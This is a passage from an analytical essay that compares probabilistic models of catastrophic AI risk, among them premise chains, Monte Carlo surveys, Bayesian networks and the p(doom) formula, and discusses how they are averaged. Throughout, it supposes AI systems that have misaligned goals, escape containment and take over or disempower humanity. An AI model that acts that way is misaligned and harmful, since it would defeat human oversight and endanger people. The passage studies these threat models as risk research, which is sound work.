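If each probability in a chain model is correctly conditional on the earlier steps, the product is correct, and splitting a step into more parts doesn't change it. This follows from the chain rule of probability, so the fallacy is in the probabilities people assign to the steps.

Jeff Kaufman made a similar defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated the chance that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death (cryonics), and Yudkowsky had cited the estimate as an extreme example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. He conceded that it's hard to reason as if several surprising things had really happened. But he thought that listing the steps still helps people avoid overlooking obstacles, and that two examples of failure don't show whether the method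 does more harm than good.

Kaufman's evidence for the method comes from business. Companies estimate what share of people will complete a process by multiplying the shares who get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a company can count how many people pass each step and correct a bad guess the following week, which nobody can do for premise 5.

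The 2023 LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* claims that estimates made by multiplying conditional probabilities are systematically too low. Its author is about 75% confident in the post's claims. Two results from the reviews fit that view. Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers who raised the fallacy as an objection, gave six answers that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%. The superforecasters' medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the overall question was 1%. Neither result proves the claim, because a direct estimate could be the mistaken one. The median for each premise may also come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match anyone's view.

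In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that the right number of steps depends on the claim. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you has several independent parts, so their probabilities should be multiplied. For other claims, one underlying cause makes several steps likely together, and Carlsmith recommends finding that cause and making it a premise. In Silver's case, the premise would have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner, with some probability left for Trump winning even if he was not.

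For AI, Carlsmith suggests very rapid progress and general incompetence in governments and companies as possible common causes. Either could make premises 4 and 5 both likely, and he told Soares that he was thinking of revising premise 5 because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may often go on to full disempowerment. To him, how hard AI is to control doesn't seem to depend on when it arrives or on how well institutions respond. He adds that evidence could still connect these questions, since someone who saw Yudkowsky proved right about one might reasonably trust him more about the others.

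### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith accepts the criticism that a chain of premises leaves out other routes to the same outcome, which is why he calls the product of his premise probabilities a lower bound. The bound applies only to his own probability of the outcome. If he has overestimated the premise probabilities, the true risk could be lower than the product.

How much the chain leaves out is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith thinks it is fairly little, since almost any story of this kind includes enormous damage and disempowerment. Soares expects more, mainly from companies accidentally deploying systems that nobody would have found attractive to deploy. The chain also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives dangerous people too much power. Lifland's answers suggest a moderate gap, with 30% for the catastrophe in the report and 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI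 in any way.

Soares objects more generally to making catastrophe, rather than survival, depend on every condition being met. Carlsmith did restate his argument as a list of ways for humanity to be fine, but any one of them is enough, so the total chance of survival is 95%. In Soares's alternative, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and a competent research culture takes the problem seriously. He illustrates this with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not his own estimates and multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

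Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three, for example if the problem is easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve in ten years. Assuming the three conditions together would be enough, the 22.5% is then a lower bound on survival, just as his own 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe. Someone who accepted both figures as lower bounds would know only that the probability of catastrophe is between 5% and 77.5% (calculated).

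*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that adding the missing routes to a model can create the opposite bias. Suppose a forecaster lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance because anything lower feels overconfident. These estimates imply a 40% chance that at least one happens. If the right figure for each route is 2%, that chance is 18% (calculated).

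## Replacing single numbers with distributions

Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40%, but a reader can't tell from that number alone whether he would have found 10% or 80% absurd. A chain model can keep this information if each step has a *probability distribution*, which spreads belief over a range of values. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws one value for each step, multiplies them, and repeats the process thousands of times to produce a range of risks. A 2022 essay used this technique to argue that most experts overestimate the risk from AI almost tenfold. The simulation was sound, but most of the reduction in estimated risk came from how the essay averaged the results.

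### The method and the Fermi paradox

The technique came from a debate about aliens. The *Fermi paradox* is the puzzle that we see no sign of any other civilisation in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars. Astronomers often estimate how many civilisations there should be with the *Drake equation*, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

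Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which nine factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2, multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. If every factor is set to its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations and would almost never be empty. When they drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average is still 100 civilisations, because a few crowded galaxies make up for many sparse ones, but the median expected number is only about nine (calculated).

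For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues collected the published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting *synthetic point estimates* had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below one. That share rose to 52% when they instead used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty. Both shares are high enough that seeing no other civilisations is not very surprising.

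Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains the idea by imagining that God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be puzzled to see none.

The method's results depend heavily on how low the ranges go. A fraction can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so widening its range mostly adds low values. One critic replaced the paper's very wide range for the origin of life with 1% to 100%, adjusted several other factors, and got a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The critic also checked six of the lowest published estimates and found that the paper had misreported four.

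### A survey of 42 people

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) applied this method to AI. Froolow, a health economist, wrote it for a contest in which the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates of AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at 15%, assuming somebody builds AGI. It considered a move to 7% or 35% a major revision, and 3% low enough to change the fund's direction.

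Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginal experts. He adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question by dropping the one about feasibility and adding one to exclude deliberate misuse. The questions set no deadline for the events they described. The table gives the average answer for each step, conditional on the earlier steps.

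| Step, once AGI exists | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
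| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

These averages are *geometric means of odds*. To calculate one, Froolow converts each of the n answers to odds, multiplies them, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For answers of 1% and 50%, this gives 9%, whereas the ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, is 25.5%.

Froolow treated the 18.7% as the estimate that ignores uncertainty. He then ran 5,000 simulations, drawing one respondent's answer at random for each step. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. The geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline estimate.

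He correctly explains that so many simulated worlds have a low risk because, as with Carlsmith's premises, one low draw can pull the whole product down and no high draw can make up for it.

Froolow also tested the result in several ways:

- Using only the self-described experts, 35% to 40% of simulated worlds had a risk below 3%.
- He got a similar share from the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, after multiplying their odds by 1.5 and assuming that AGI is built. He admits that the 1.5 has no justification beyond matching the fund's overall figure.
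- Merging steps that might be redundant left four instead of six. Very low risks became less common, but the geometric mean hardly moved.
- When he varied Carlsmith's own numbers by no more than 1%, the simulation roughly reproduced Carlsmith's original estimate, so the skew depends on a wide spread of answers.

A reader of the essay proposed a harsher test, dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question. This raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk worlds were still common, but much of the headline result depended on a few extreme answers. Froolow called this an important limitation he had overlooked.

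### What uncertainty does to the average

Suppose a chain has two steps, and each has an equal chance of being 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, so a simulation would report that we probably live in a low-risk world. But their arithmetic mean is 25%, exactly what a forecaster would get by multiplying the two averages of 50%. This holds for any number of independent steps:

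mean of the product = product of the means

Uncertainty about independent steps therefore makes low risks more common without lowering the arithmetic mean. Froolow's data confirm this. His 5,000 simulated risks had an arithmetic mean of 9.65%, and when a reader asked him to multiply the arithmetic means of the six steps instead, he got 9.74%. He attributed the small difference to missing answers.

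The estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% because the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%, has opposite effects at two stages of the calculation. Many answers to the individual steps were close to 100%, so averaging each step this way and then multiplying the averages gave 18.7%, about twice the product of the arithmetic means. Many of the simulated totals were close to 0%, so averaging them the same way gave 1.6%, far below their arithmetic mean.

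To find the chance that we are alone, Sandberg and colleagues in principle take the chance of an empty galaxy for each possible expected number of civilisations, then average those chances arithmetically rather than geometrically. Uncertainty matters so much in their case because the chance of an empty galaxy isn't proportional to the expected number of civilisations. It is negligible at both 100 and a million, but close to 100% at 0.001. In Froolow's model, each simulated risk is already the chance of the event in question, so the corresponding step is to take the arithmetic mean of the simulated risks, which is 9.6%.

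Another reader showed that 1.6% can't be the overall probability implied by the simulation. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

### Keeping each person's answers together

The simulation also breaks up each respondent's set of answers. It can combine one person's view of how hard safe AI is to build with another's view of whether humans could contain an unsafe system. That makes sense only if the answers to different steps are unrelated. For two steps X and Y, the general rule is:

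mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y)

The *covariance* is positive when high values of X tend to come with high values of Y. In the two-step example, if both steps are 10% or both are 90%, the possible products are 1% and 81%, and their mean is 41% instead of 25%.

The effect grows with the number of steps. One commenter imagined two people, one who gives each of six steps a 10% probability and one who gives each step 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%. The table shows three ways to combine the two people's estimates.

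| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two totals | 47% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the two totals | 0.4% |
| Arithmetic mean after shuffling answers between steps (calculated) | 2.6% |

The 47% figure is based on the assumption that one of the two people is right about every step. Shuffling their answers produces 64 equally likely combinations, 62 of which match neither person's views. In 63 of the 64, at least one answer comes from the optimist, which is enough to keep the risk below 10%. But if the optimist turned out to be wrong about the first two steps, most people would trust the optimist less on the third, and the shuffled model can't represent that.

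Froolow called this the strongest objection to his method. He still thought 0.4% was a better summary than 47%, because the arithmetic mean treats an estimate of one in a million as if it were roughly 1%. But he thought both numbers were misleading without the full distribution. He also published the correlations between his respondents' answers and judged them too weak to overturn the result.

His data do show some clustering. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers. Three people gave three or more of them, but fewer than one person would be expected to do so if the 19 had been scattered at random (calculated).

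Froolow later multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the products, which lets readers separate the effect of shuffling from that of the averaging rule.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Shuffling the answers across respondents cuts the arithmetic mean by almost half. Switching to the geometric mean of odds cuts the estimate by a factor of 7.5 when each respondent's answers stay together and by a factor of six when they are shuffled (calculated). Most of the "dissolving" is therefore due to the averaging rule. Some respondents skipped questions, which makes the comparison imperfect, but missing answers are unlikely to explain differences this large.

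Multiplying each person's own six answers before averaging gives 2.3%, which also casts doubt on how well those answers represent what people believe. When Froolow asked respondents for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%, which he considered consistent with the 18.7% from the table. The 2.3% is about a tenth of the direct figure. A few tiny products may have pulled it down. The low figure also fits the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting an event into many steps makes people underestimate its probability.

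Correlations between inputs can come from facts about the world as well as from people's temperaments. Froolow gives the example of AGI built by simulating a human brain, which might arrive with human values already in place. How AGI is invented would then affect how hard it is to make safe, so the model can't sample the two independently. He tried to adapt the method to allow for this but concluded that it required more statistical skill than he had.

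### Which average gives fair betting odds

The Future Fund's contest defined a probability as the odds at which the fund would be equally willing to bet on either side. By that standard, whether Froolow's result differed dramatically from the fund's estimate depended on the choice of average. One average gave a risk of 1.6%, well below the fund's 3% threshold, while the other gave 9.6%, within the 7% to 35% range around the fund's existing estimate.

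A commenter tested the averages with two coins. A fair coin decides whether a second coin will land heads 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so the chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9% for heads and, by symmetry, 9.9% for tails, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100%. However, Froolow had used the geometric mean of *odds*, which gives the right answer here because the geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is 1 to 1, or 50%.

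The commenter then changed the example so that you win only if two coins both land heads. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which makes 25% overall. The geometric mean of odds gives 9% (calculated). A bet that pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose gains $5 on average at 25%, but at 9% you would expect to lose $11 and would turn down a good bet (calculated).

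Froolow replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and saw no principled reason to choose either average. He noted that the contest allowed entrants to use other conceptions of probability, and repeated that the distribution mattered more than any summary of it. He had suggested in a footnote that some rules for scoring forecasts favour the geometric mean, but later withdrew the suggestion. Under two common rules, the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecaster who knows the possible risks and their weights gets the best expected score by reporting the arithmetic mean.

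The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when combining several people's forecasts. One of its advocates, quoted in the discussion, says it outperformed the arithmetic mean and the median in two large comparisons. It also responds to evidence as a single Bayesian would. If two people at 1% and 50% both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, each person's odds rise tenfold. The geometric mean of their odds also rises tenfold, taking their combined probability from 9% to 50%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities goes from 25.5% to 50%, which is only a threefold rise in the odds (calculated).

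But the same advocate recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another. Froolow's simulated worlds exclude one another because each is a complete set of values for the six steps, and at most one set can be right. So the commenter is right about how to average the simulated worlds when the goal is betting odds. The geometric mean of odds is still defensible for pooling the respondents' estimates before any simulation.

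The commenter proposed that a forecaster pool people's answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, simulate any remaining uncertainty about the steps, and bet on the arithmetic mean of the results. For Froolow's survey, pooling gives the averages in the table of steps. If the remaining errors are independent and average out to zero, the arithmetic mean of the results is the product of those averages, 18.7%, which is the number the essay was meant to correct.

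### Finding the step worth studying

Even if the bet depends only on the mean, the distribution can help people decide what to investigate. Froolow compares AI risk to buying a house in an area where some houses have dangerous wiring. Suppose the buyer estimates a 10% annual risk of fire, then learns that the risk is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for all others. The average may still be 10%, but the buyer now has a reason to find out who did the wiring. The buyer should replace the wiring or sell if it was the bad electrician, and can skip the expensive insurance if it was someone else.

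A house buyer can use a distribution of risks because the buyer can check who wired the house. A critic pointed out that the same 10% can be divided in endless ways, such as an even chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% with 0.1% otherwise, and that the division alone doesn't tell anyone what to do. It helps only if it reflects a real difference that people can discover or change. Froolow's survey can't fully establish that it does, because it asked for single numbers. Someone who thinks survival depends on a coin toss in 2040 and someone who thinks safe AI is either very easy or almost impossible could both answer 50%. The spread in his results therefore shows how much people disagree with each other but leaves out each person's own uncertainty.

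Subject to that limitation, the simulation shows where the disagreement matters. Froolow compared the answers that produced simulated worlds where the risk was below 3% with those that produced worlds where it was above 35%. Answers about the incentives to build AGI were much the same in both groups, so learning more about incentives would do little to show which kind of world we are in. The groups differed most on whether somebody would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task, and on whether people could contain a misaligned system that had the power to do great damage, or it would go on to disempower humanity. He recommends studying containment first, since deliberate misuse would be disastrous anyway.

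The table of averages supports this. With the other steps held at the full group's values, changing the containment step from 10% to 95% moves the product from 3% to 31%, while changing the incentives step from 90% to 100% moves it only from 17% to 19% (calculated). Containment was also the main difference between the experts and the full group, and it accounts for a little over half of the gap between their totals. Putting the experts' 75.9% into the full group's chain raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with the experts' 29.6% (calculated). Froolow's claim that containment accounts for almost all of the gap is therefore an exaggeration.

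Sandberg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they updated their distributions on the absence of visible aliens. This evidence bore on the whole chain of factors, but it mostly changed their estimate of the factor they had been least certain about. Depending on how they modelled the evidence, the median fraction of habitable planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of about two at most.

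Containment may also be the step that the six-step chain represents worst. Froolow acknowledges that his model assumes only one AGI is ever built. If developers build several, people have to contain every one. With five systems, a 90% chance of containing each gives a 59% chance of containing them all, if the outcomes are independent (calculated). Putting a distribution on a single containment step does not show whether the model should have one such step or five.

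## Network models with dependence and alternative routes

In the example of five AGIs, each with a 90% chance of containment, the 41% chance that at least one escapes depends on the outcomes being independent. They may not be, because several developers might rely on the same method of control. Suppose all five systems use a method that has a 90% chance of being sound, and that a sound method contains each system 99% of the time, while a flawed one contains each only 9% of the time. Each system still has a 90% chance of containment overall, but the chance that at least one escapes falls to 14% (calculated).

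The shared method lowers the risk here because a single escape is enough for disaster, and the escapes now tend to happen together. In a chain model, where every step must happen, a shared cause that makes all the steps more likely raises the risk instead. A modeller who leaves out a shared cause therefore can't assume that the omission overstates the risk. A Bayesian network can represent both situations because its arrows can run from one cause to several effects and from several causes to one effect.

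### From fault trees to probability tables

An early model of this kind for AI used a *fault tree*, a format engineers developed for problems such as nuclear power plant safety. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) puts the catastrophe at the top and joins the events below it with logic gates. An AND gate requires all of its input events to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one.

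The paper models a major global catastrophe, such as extinction, that can occur only if six conditions all hold. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, somebody must build the first self-improving system, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the system safe goals must also fail, the system must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. The paper does not count humanity's loss of control over its own destiny as a catastrophe by itself, so its definition is narrower than Carlsmith's.

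Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Their gates need none, since a gate is equivalent to a table containing only 0% and 100%. A Bayesian network allows any value in between, which is more realistic but requires someone to supply the values. A yes/no variable with one yes/no cause needs two probabilities, one for each state of the cause. Each additional yes/no cause doubles the number, so a variable with four causes needs 16.

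### Pilditch's two errors

Toby Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inference problems and not in AI, entered a network in the same contest as Froolow. In *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, he names two errors that estimates like Carlsmith's may make. They can oversimplify the structure by multiplying probabilities along a single chain of causes and effects when the real causes overlap. They can also fail to "unpack" a proposition, so that a single probability rests on unstated assumptions.

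Pilditch illustrates the second error with an example in which AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible and, if it is feasible, an 80% chance of being built. The overall probability that somebody builds it is therefore 24%. He then adds a 60% chance that people have an incentive to build AGI. If AGI is feasible, the chance that somebody builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without it, which brings the overall probability to 17%. Pilditch concludes that the simpler model overestimated the probability.

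But the original 80% is incompatible with the new beliefs. With a 60% chance of an incentive and only a 5% chance of success without one, the chance of building a feasible AGI is at most 62%, even if success is certain when the incentive exists (calculated). Adding the incentive was useful because it exposed this conflict, but it doesn't show which number was wrong. If the original probability had already accounted for incentives correctly, both models would give the same answer.

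### Seventy-three probabilities

Pilditch's full network has 11 yes/no propositions. He arranges them like a criminal case, in which an AGI needs means, motive and opportunity to cause a catastrophe, or "X-event". The means is sufficient power, the motive is a misaligned goal, and the opportunity is the ability to escape human control. The AGI must also exist, and people's incentive to build and deploy it affects both its existence and the final outcome. Five propositions have no causes in the network, so he gives them starting probabilities.

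| Starting proposition | Probability by 2070 | What it directly affects |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is affordable to build | 65% | Whether anyone builds it |
| A viable design exists | 65% | Goals, escape, power and building |
| People can't recognise the AGI's dangers | 50% | Incentive |
| People don't understand the system they put it into | 40% | Goals and escape |
| That system gives an AGI the means for catastrophe | 20% | Power |

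The whole network needs 73 probabilities. Pilditch sets 43 of them to zero on logical grounds. For example, an AGI without a viable design can't escape anyone's control. That leaves 30 to judge, five times as many as in Carlsmith's chain (calculated). Using arrows to show which propositions depend on each other still requires far fewer probabilities than a table covering every combination of the 11 yes/no propositions, which would need 2,047 independent entries.

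Many of the 30 probabilities are harder to judge than Carlsmith's six. Incentive has four causes, so its table has 16 rows. One row concerns how much people would want an AGI that they knew had suitable goals but was uncontrollable and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Pilditch fills eight of the rows with the same 80%, reasoning that dangers people can't see won't discourage them. He marks the values that experts have not yet analysed and calls them plausible placeholders.

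He then ran the network 10,000 times for each year, drawing the inputs from distributions. The probability of catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100. Given that somebody has built AGI, the 2070 figure was 5.32%.

### What moved the estimate

The 1.68% estimate is about a third of Carlsmith's 5% for the same date. Pilditch leaves sensitivity analysis to future work, but his published tables are complete enough to recalculate the result. His central values give 1.6%, slightly below the simulated 1.68%. The table below shows the calculated effect of two of his choices on the estimate.

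| Version of the network | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Pilditch's central values | 1.6% |
| A single 65% covers both design and affordability | 2.4% |
| Incentive stays at 80% even if people see the danger | 2.9% |
| Both changes | 4.5% |

The first change concerns a missing arrow between affordable AGI and a viable design. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that systems would be both possible and affordable to build. Pilditch gives 65% to each separately and treats them as independent, so the chance of both is 42%. That is too low if progress in AI tends to bring cheaper computing and better designs together. The 2.4% assumes that they always arrive together.

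The second change depends on one of the 73 entries. If people can see that an AGI has misaligned goals and can escape their control, Pilditch puts the chance of an incentive to build and deploy it at 1%. Since every catastrophe in his network requires both properties, this entry roughly halves the result. Raising it from 1% to 30% gives 2.1%. Someone who expects competing companies to deploy systems they know to be dangerous would set it much higher. He allows for competition elsewhere in the network, by giving a 50% chance that somebody builds a feasible AGI without the incentive and a 10% chance that catastrophe follows if the other conditions hold.

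Making both changes brings the estimate close to Carlsmith's, but partly by coincidence, because other inputs also differ. For example, Carlsmith has no separate premise for the 20% chance that the surrounding system gives an AGI the means for catastrophe. Raising that input by one of Pilditch's standard deviations, to 34%, increases the original estimate from 1.6% to 2.7% (calculated).

One shared cause he did include, people's failure to understand the surrounding system, makes both misaligned goals and escape more likely, but it has little effect on the chance of both happening together. Given a viable design, the network puts that chance at 47.2%, compared with 46.2% if the two were treated as independent (calculated).

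The estimate remained sensitive to its assumptions, but the extra structure moved much of that sensitivity from six visible premises to one row of a table and one missing arrow in the network, which few readers would think to check. A critic who finds them can at least state the disagreement precisely. Arguing over whether a company would knowingly deploy a dangerous AGI is more productive than arguing over an 80% probability for "incentives" without specifying what people knew.

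### Two routes to the same outcome

Adding a second route to catastrophe does reduce one kind of sensitivity. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment and let it happen in two ways:

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

Here p1 is the probability that *transformative AI* arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The probability that it then takes over the most important decisions is p2. It may have the wrong goals from the beginning, with probability p3. If its goals are right at first, p4 is the probability that it can't correct them later, when circumstances change or side effects build up. The first two probabilities belong to both routes, so the formula can also be written as:

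p(doom) = p1·p2 × [1 − (1 − p3)·(1 − p4)]

Growiec and Prettner chose their illustrative values to roughly match published estimates by well-known people. The next table shows the calculated effect of halving either the shared p2 or the route-specific p3 in six of their scenarios.

| Scenario | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p(doom) | With half of p2 | With half of p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 36% | 67% |
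| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 9% | 16% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 0.19% | 0.29% |

Halving p2 always halves the result, but halving p3 lowers it by only 8% to 24% of its value, because some of the worlds that avoid bad goals at first go wrong later. When p4 is 80%, four out of five of them do, so progress on the initial problem achieves little unless people also solve the later one. For the same reason, a critic who denies only the first route can't bring the total to zero. With p3 at zero, the "Radically Agnostic" scenario still gives 12.5%, whereas setting any step in a chain model to zero removes all the risk.

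Leaving out a route lowers the estimate proportionally more for people who are optimistic about the other route. Without the p4 term, the "Grok Will Know Better" estimate falls by nearly half, from 15% to 8%, while the "20% for Alignment or Control" estimate falls by about a sixth, from 73% to 61% (calculated).

Two scenarios in the table have almost the same total but would respond differently to the arrival of transformative AI. If the other values stayed the same, "Radically Agnostic" would double to 38%, while "Machines of Loving Grace" would stay at 20% because it already assumes that the technology will arrive (calculated).

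The formula has no term for the chance that humanity survives a takeover by an AI with bad goals, so it implicitly sets that chance to zero. If people had a 50% chance of surviving on either route, every total in the table would halve. The formula also assigns no existential risk to AI that does not take over, though *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total.

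### Weighing a model against the outside view

Even a detailed model may be wrong in ways its inputs don't show, so some modellers combine its result with a less detailed estimate. The report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate. In 2023 members of the project built an interactive model of roughly 150 components around Carlsmith's six premises. Users could enter their own probabilities or use those of his reviewers, add uncertainty, and weigh the result against several outside views.

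The builders' illustrative settings gave a 0.37% chance of existential catastrophe, which they said many AI safety specialists would find extremely optimistic. The reviewers' median was 9.15%. When the builders instead fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise and multiplied draws from these distributions, half of the results were below 1% and about a tenth were above 15%.

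They also started from Carlsmith's estimates and gradually increased the uncertainty around each one. The median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed, as the rule for averaging products predicts. They point out that the median rises instead in a model where survival requires every condition to be met. Suppose there are two such conditions, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of being met. Catastrophe then has a probability of at least 91% in three of the four cases and 19% in the fourth (calculated). The mean is 75%, the same as if each condition had a 50% chance of being met. The direction in which the median moves therefore depends on how the modeller set up the problem and gives no reason to change a bet.

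For the outside view, the builders considered five kinds of argument:

- More intelligent species have displaced others.
- Past predictions of existential catastrophe have often been wrong.
- It would be surprising if this century were the most important in history.
- Long-range forecasts made without feedback tend to be unreliable.
- People often overestimate how much a new technology will change the world.

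Users rate from 0 to 1 how strongly such arguments support expecting a catastrophe, and choose how much weight to give the six-step model relative to them. A weight of three means the model counts three times as much as the outside view.

At a later workshop, research fellows who discussed the model thought its default gave the outside view too little weight, and proposed a ratio of 1 to 1. They noted that financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI were close, and that few people outside the field had thoroughly examined the arguments, especially those about how hard AI is to control. Some also thought the absence of visible aliens suggested that civilisations destroy themselves in ways that fit poorly with an AI takeover.

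The ratio of the weights matters less than the probability the user assigns to the outside view. Suppose the six-step model gives 5% and the outside view gives 1%. A simple weighted average is 4% if the weights are 3 to 1 in favor of the six-step model, and 3% if they are equal. If the outside view gives 20% instead, because the user finds the comparison with species convincing, the averages are 9% and 13% (calculated). Moving to equal weights lowers the estimate in the first case and raises it in the second. The user again has to choose a reference class, but does so implicitly by setting a slider.

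The model's diagram can also make its calculation look more complex than it is. The central calculation is still Carlsmith's product. Dashed arrows connect some considerations to the outside-view ratings, but they are only reminders for users and don't affect the result. The builders accept that the six premises are probably correlated, but the model treats their uncertainties as independent.

The workshop also identified a dependence that the product handles badly. Premise 3 can be true while some developers have safe AI systems, which might help defend against the dangerous ones. Suppose such defenders exist in half of the worlds where premise 3 holds. Without them, a trillion dollars of damage has a 90% chance of occurring and then a 50% chance of growing into full disempowerment. With them, the chances are 40% and 10%. Averaging each step across the worlds and then multiplying gives 19.5%,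 but multiplying the steps within each kind of world and then averaging gives 24.5% (calculated). A network could represent this dependence with only one more variable, but someone would have to estimate how likely the defenders are and how much they help.

### Networks built by language models

Building such networks by hand takes a long time. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, describes a prototype that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. The language model first lists the claims in a text and the causal links between them. A person can then check this structure. Next, the software generates a question for every entry in the probability tables, and the language model searches the text for answers.

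A statement such as "we assign 70% probability" is easy to convert, but most arguments use vaguer words. The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* demonstrates the system of the same name on a text containing the claim that people usually don't run a sprinkler when it rains. The system converts this into a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on in the rain, though many readers would take "usually don't" to mean 10% or 20%.

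Authors also leave most table entries unstated. The prototype fills these gaps using the *maximum entropy* principle, which chooses the most uncertain value consistent with what is known. For a yes/no question with no other information, that value is 50%. The chapter calls such estimates conservative, but they can change the result substantially. If Pilditch had not stated his 1% estimate for the incentive to deploy a visibly dangerous AGI, the default 50% would have raised his central result from 1.6% to 2.4% (calculated).

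The instructions given to the language model also change the network. One of Meyer's early prompts led it to invent claims to fill in arguments that seemed unfinished, and to confuse causes with logical support. A later prompt produced usable networks but inconsistent names. Even with fixed instructions and the randomness setting at zero, different runs can produce slightly different structures and probabilities. A small difference in structure can change the answer. For example, a run that missed the arrow from visible danger to incentive in Pilditch's argument, and kept incentive at 80%, would give 2.9% instead of 1.6%.

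Evidence on the prototype's accuracy is limited. *AMTAIR* leaves comprehensive validation to future work, and the chapter *Discussion* proposes tests with contradictory and misleading texts but does not run them. *Bucknall Case Study* describes one validation exercise in which two people mapped the argument of a 2022 paper by hand. Human summaries can also introduce errors. The thesis's account of Carlsmith's argument, in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists six probabilities that multiply to 6.4% but states a total of about 5%, and several of the six probabilities differ from his published values.

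*Discussion* argues that if different reasonable systems extract similar networks and reach similar policy conclusions, the results are robust. Agreement would be weaker evidence of robustness if the systems use language models trained on much of the same text, since they could all misread a passage in the same way. Disagreement may be more useful. Meyer found that the prototype often struggled to decide whether one claim supported another because the author had left it unclear, and in such cases a person can ask the author.

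## One forecaster's calculation, published twice

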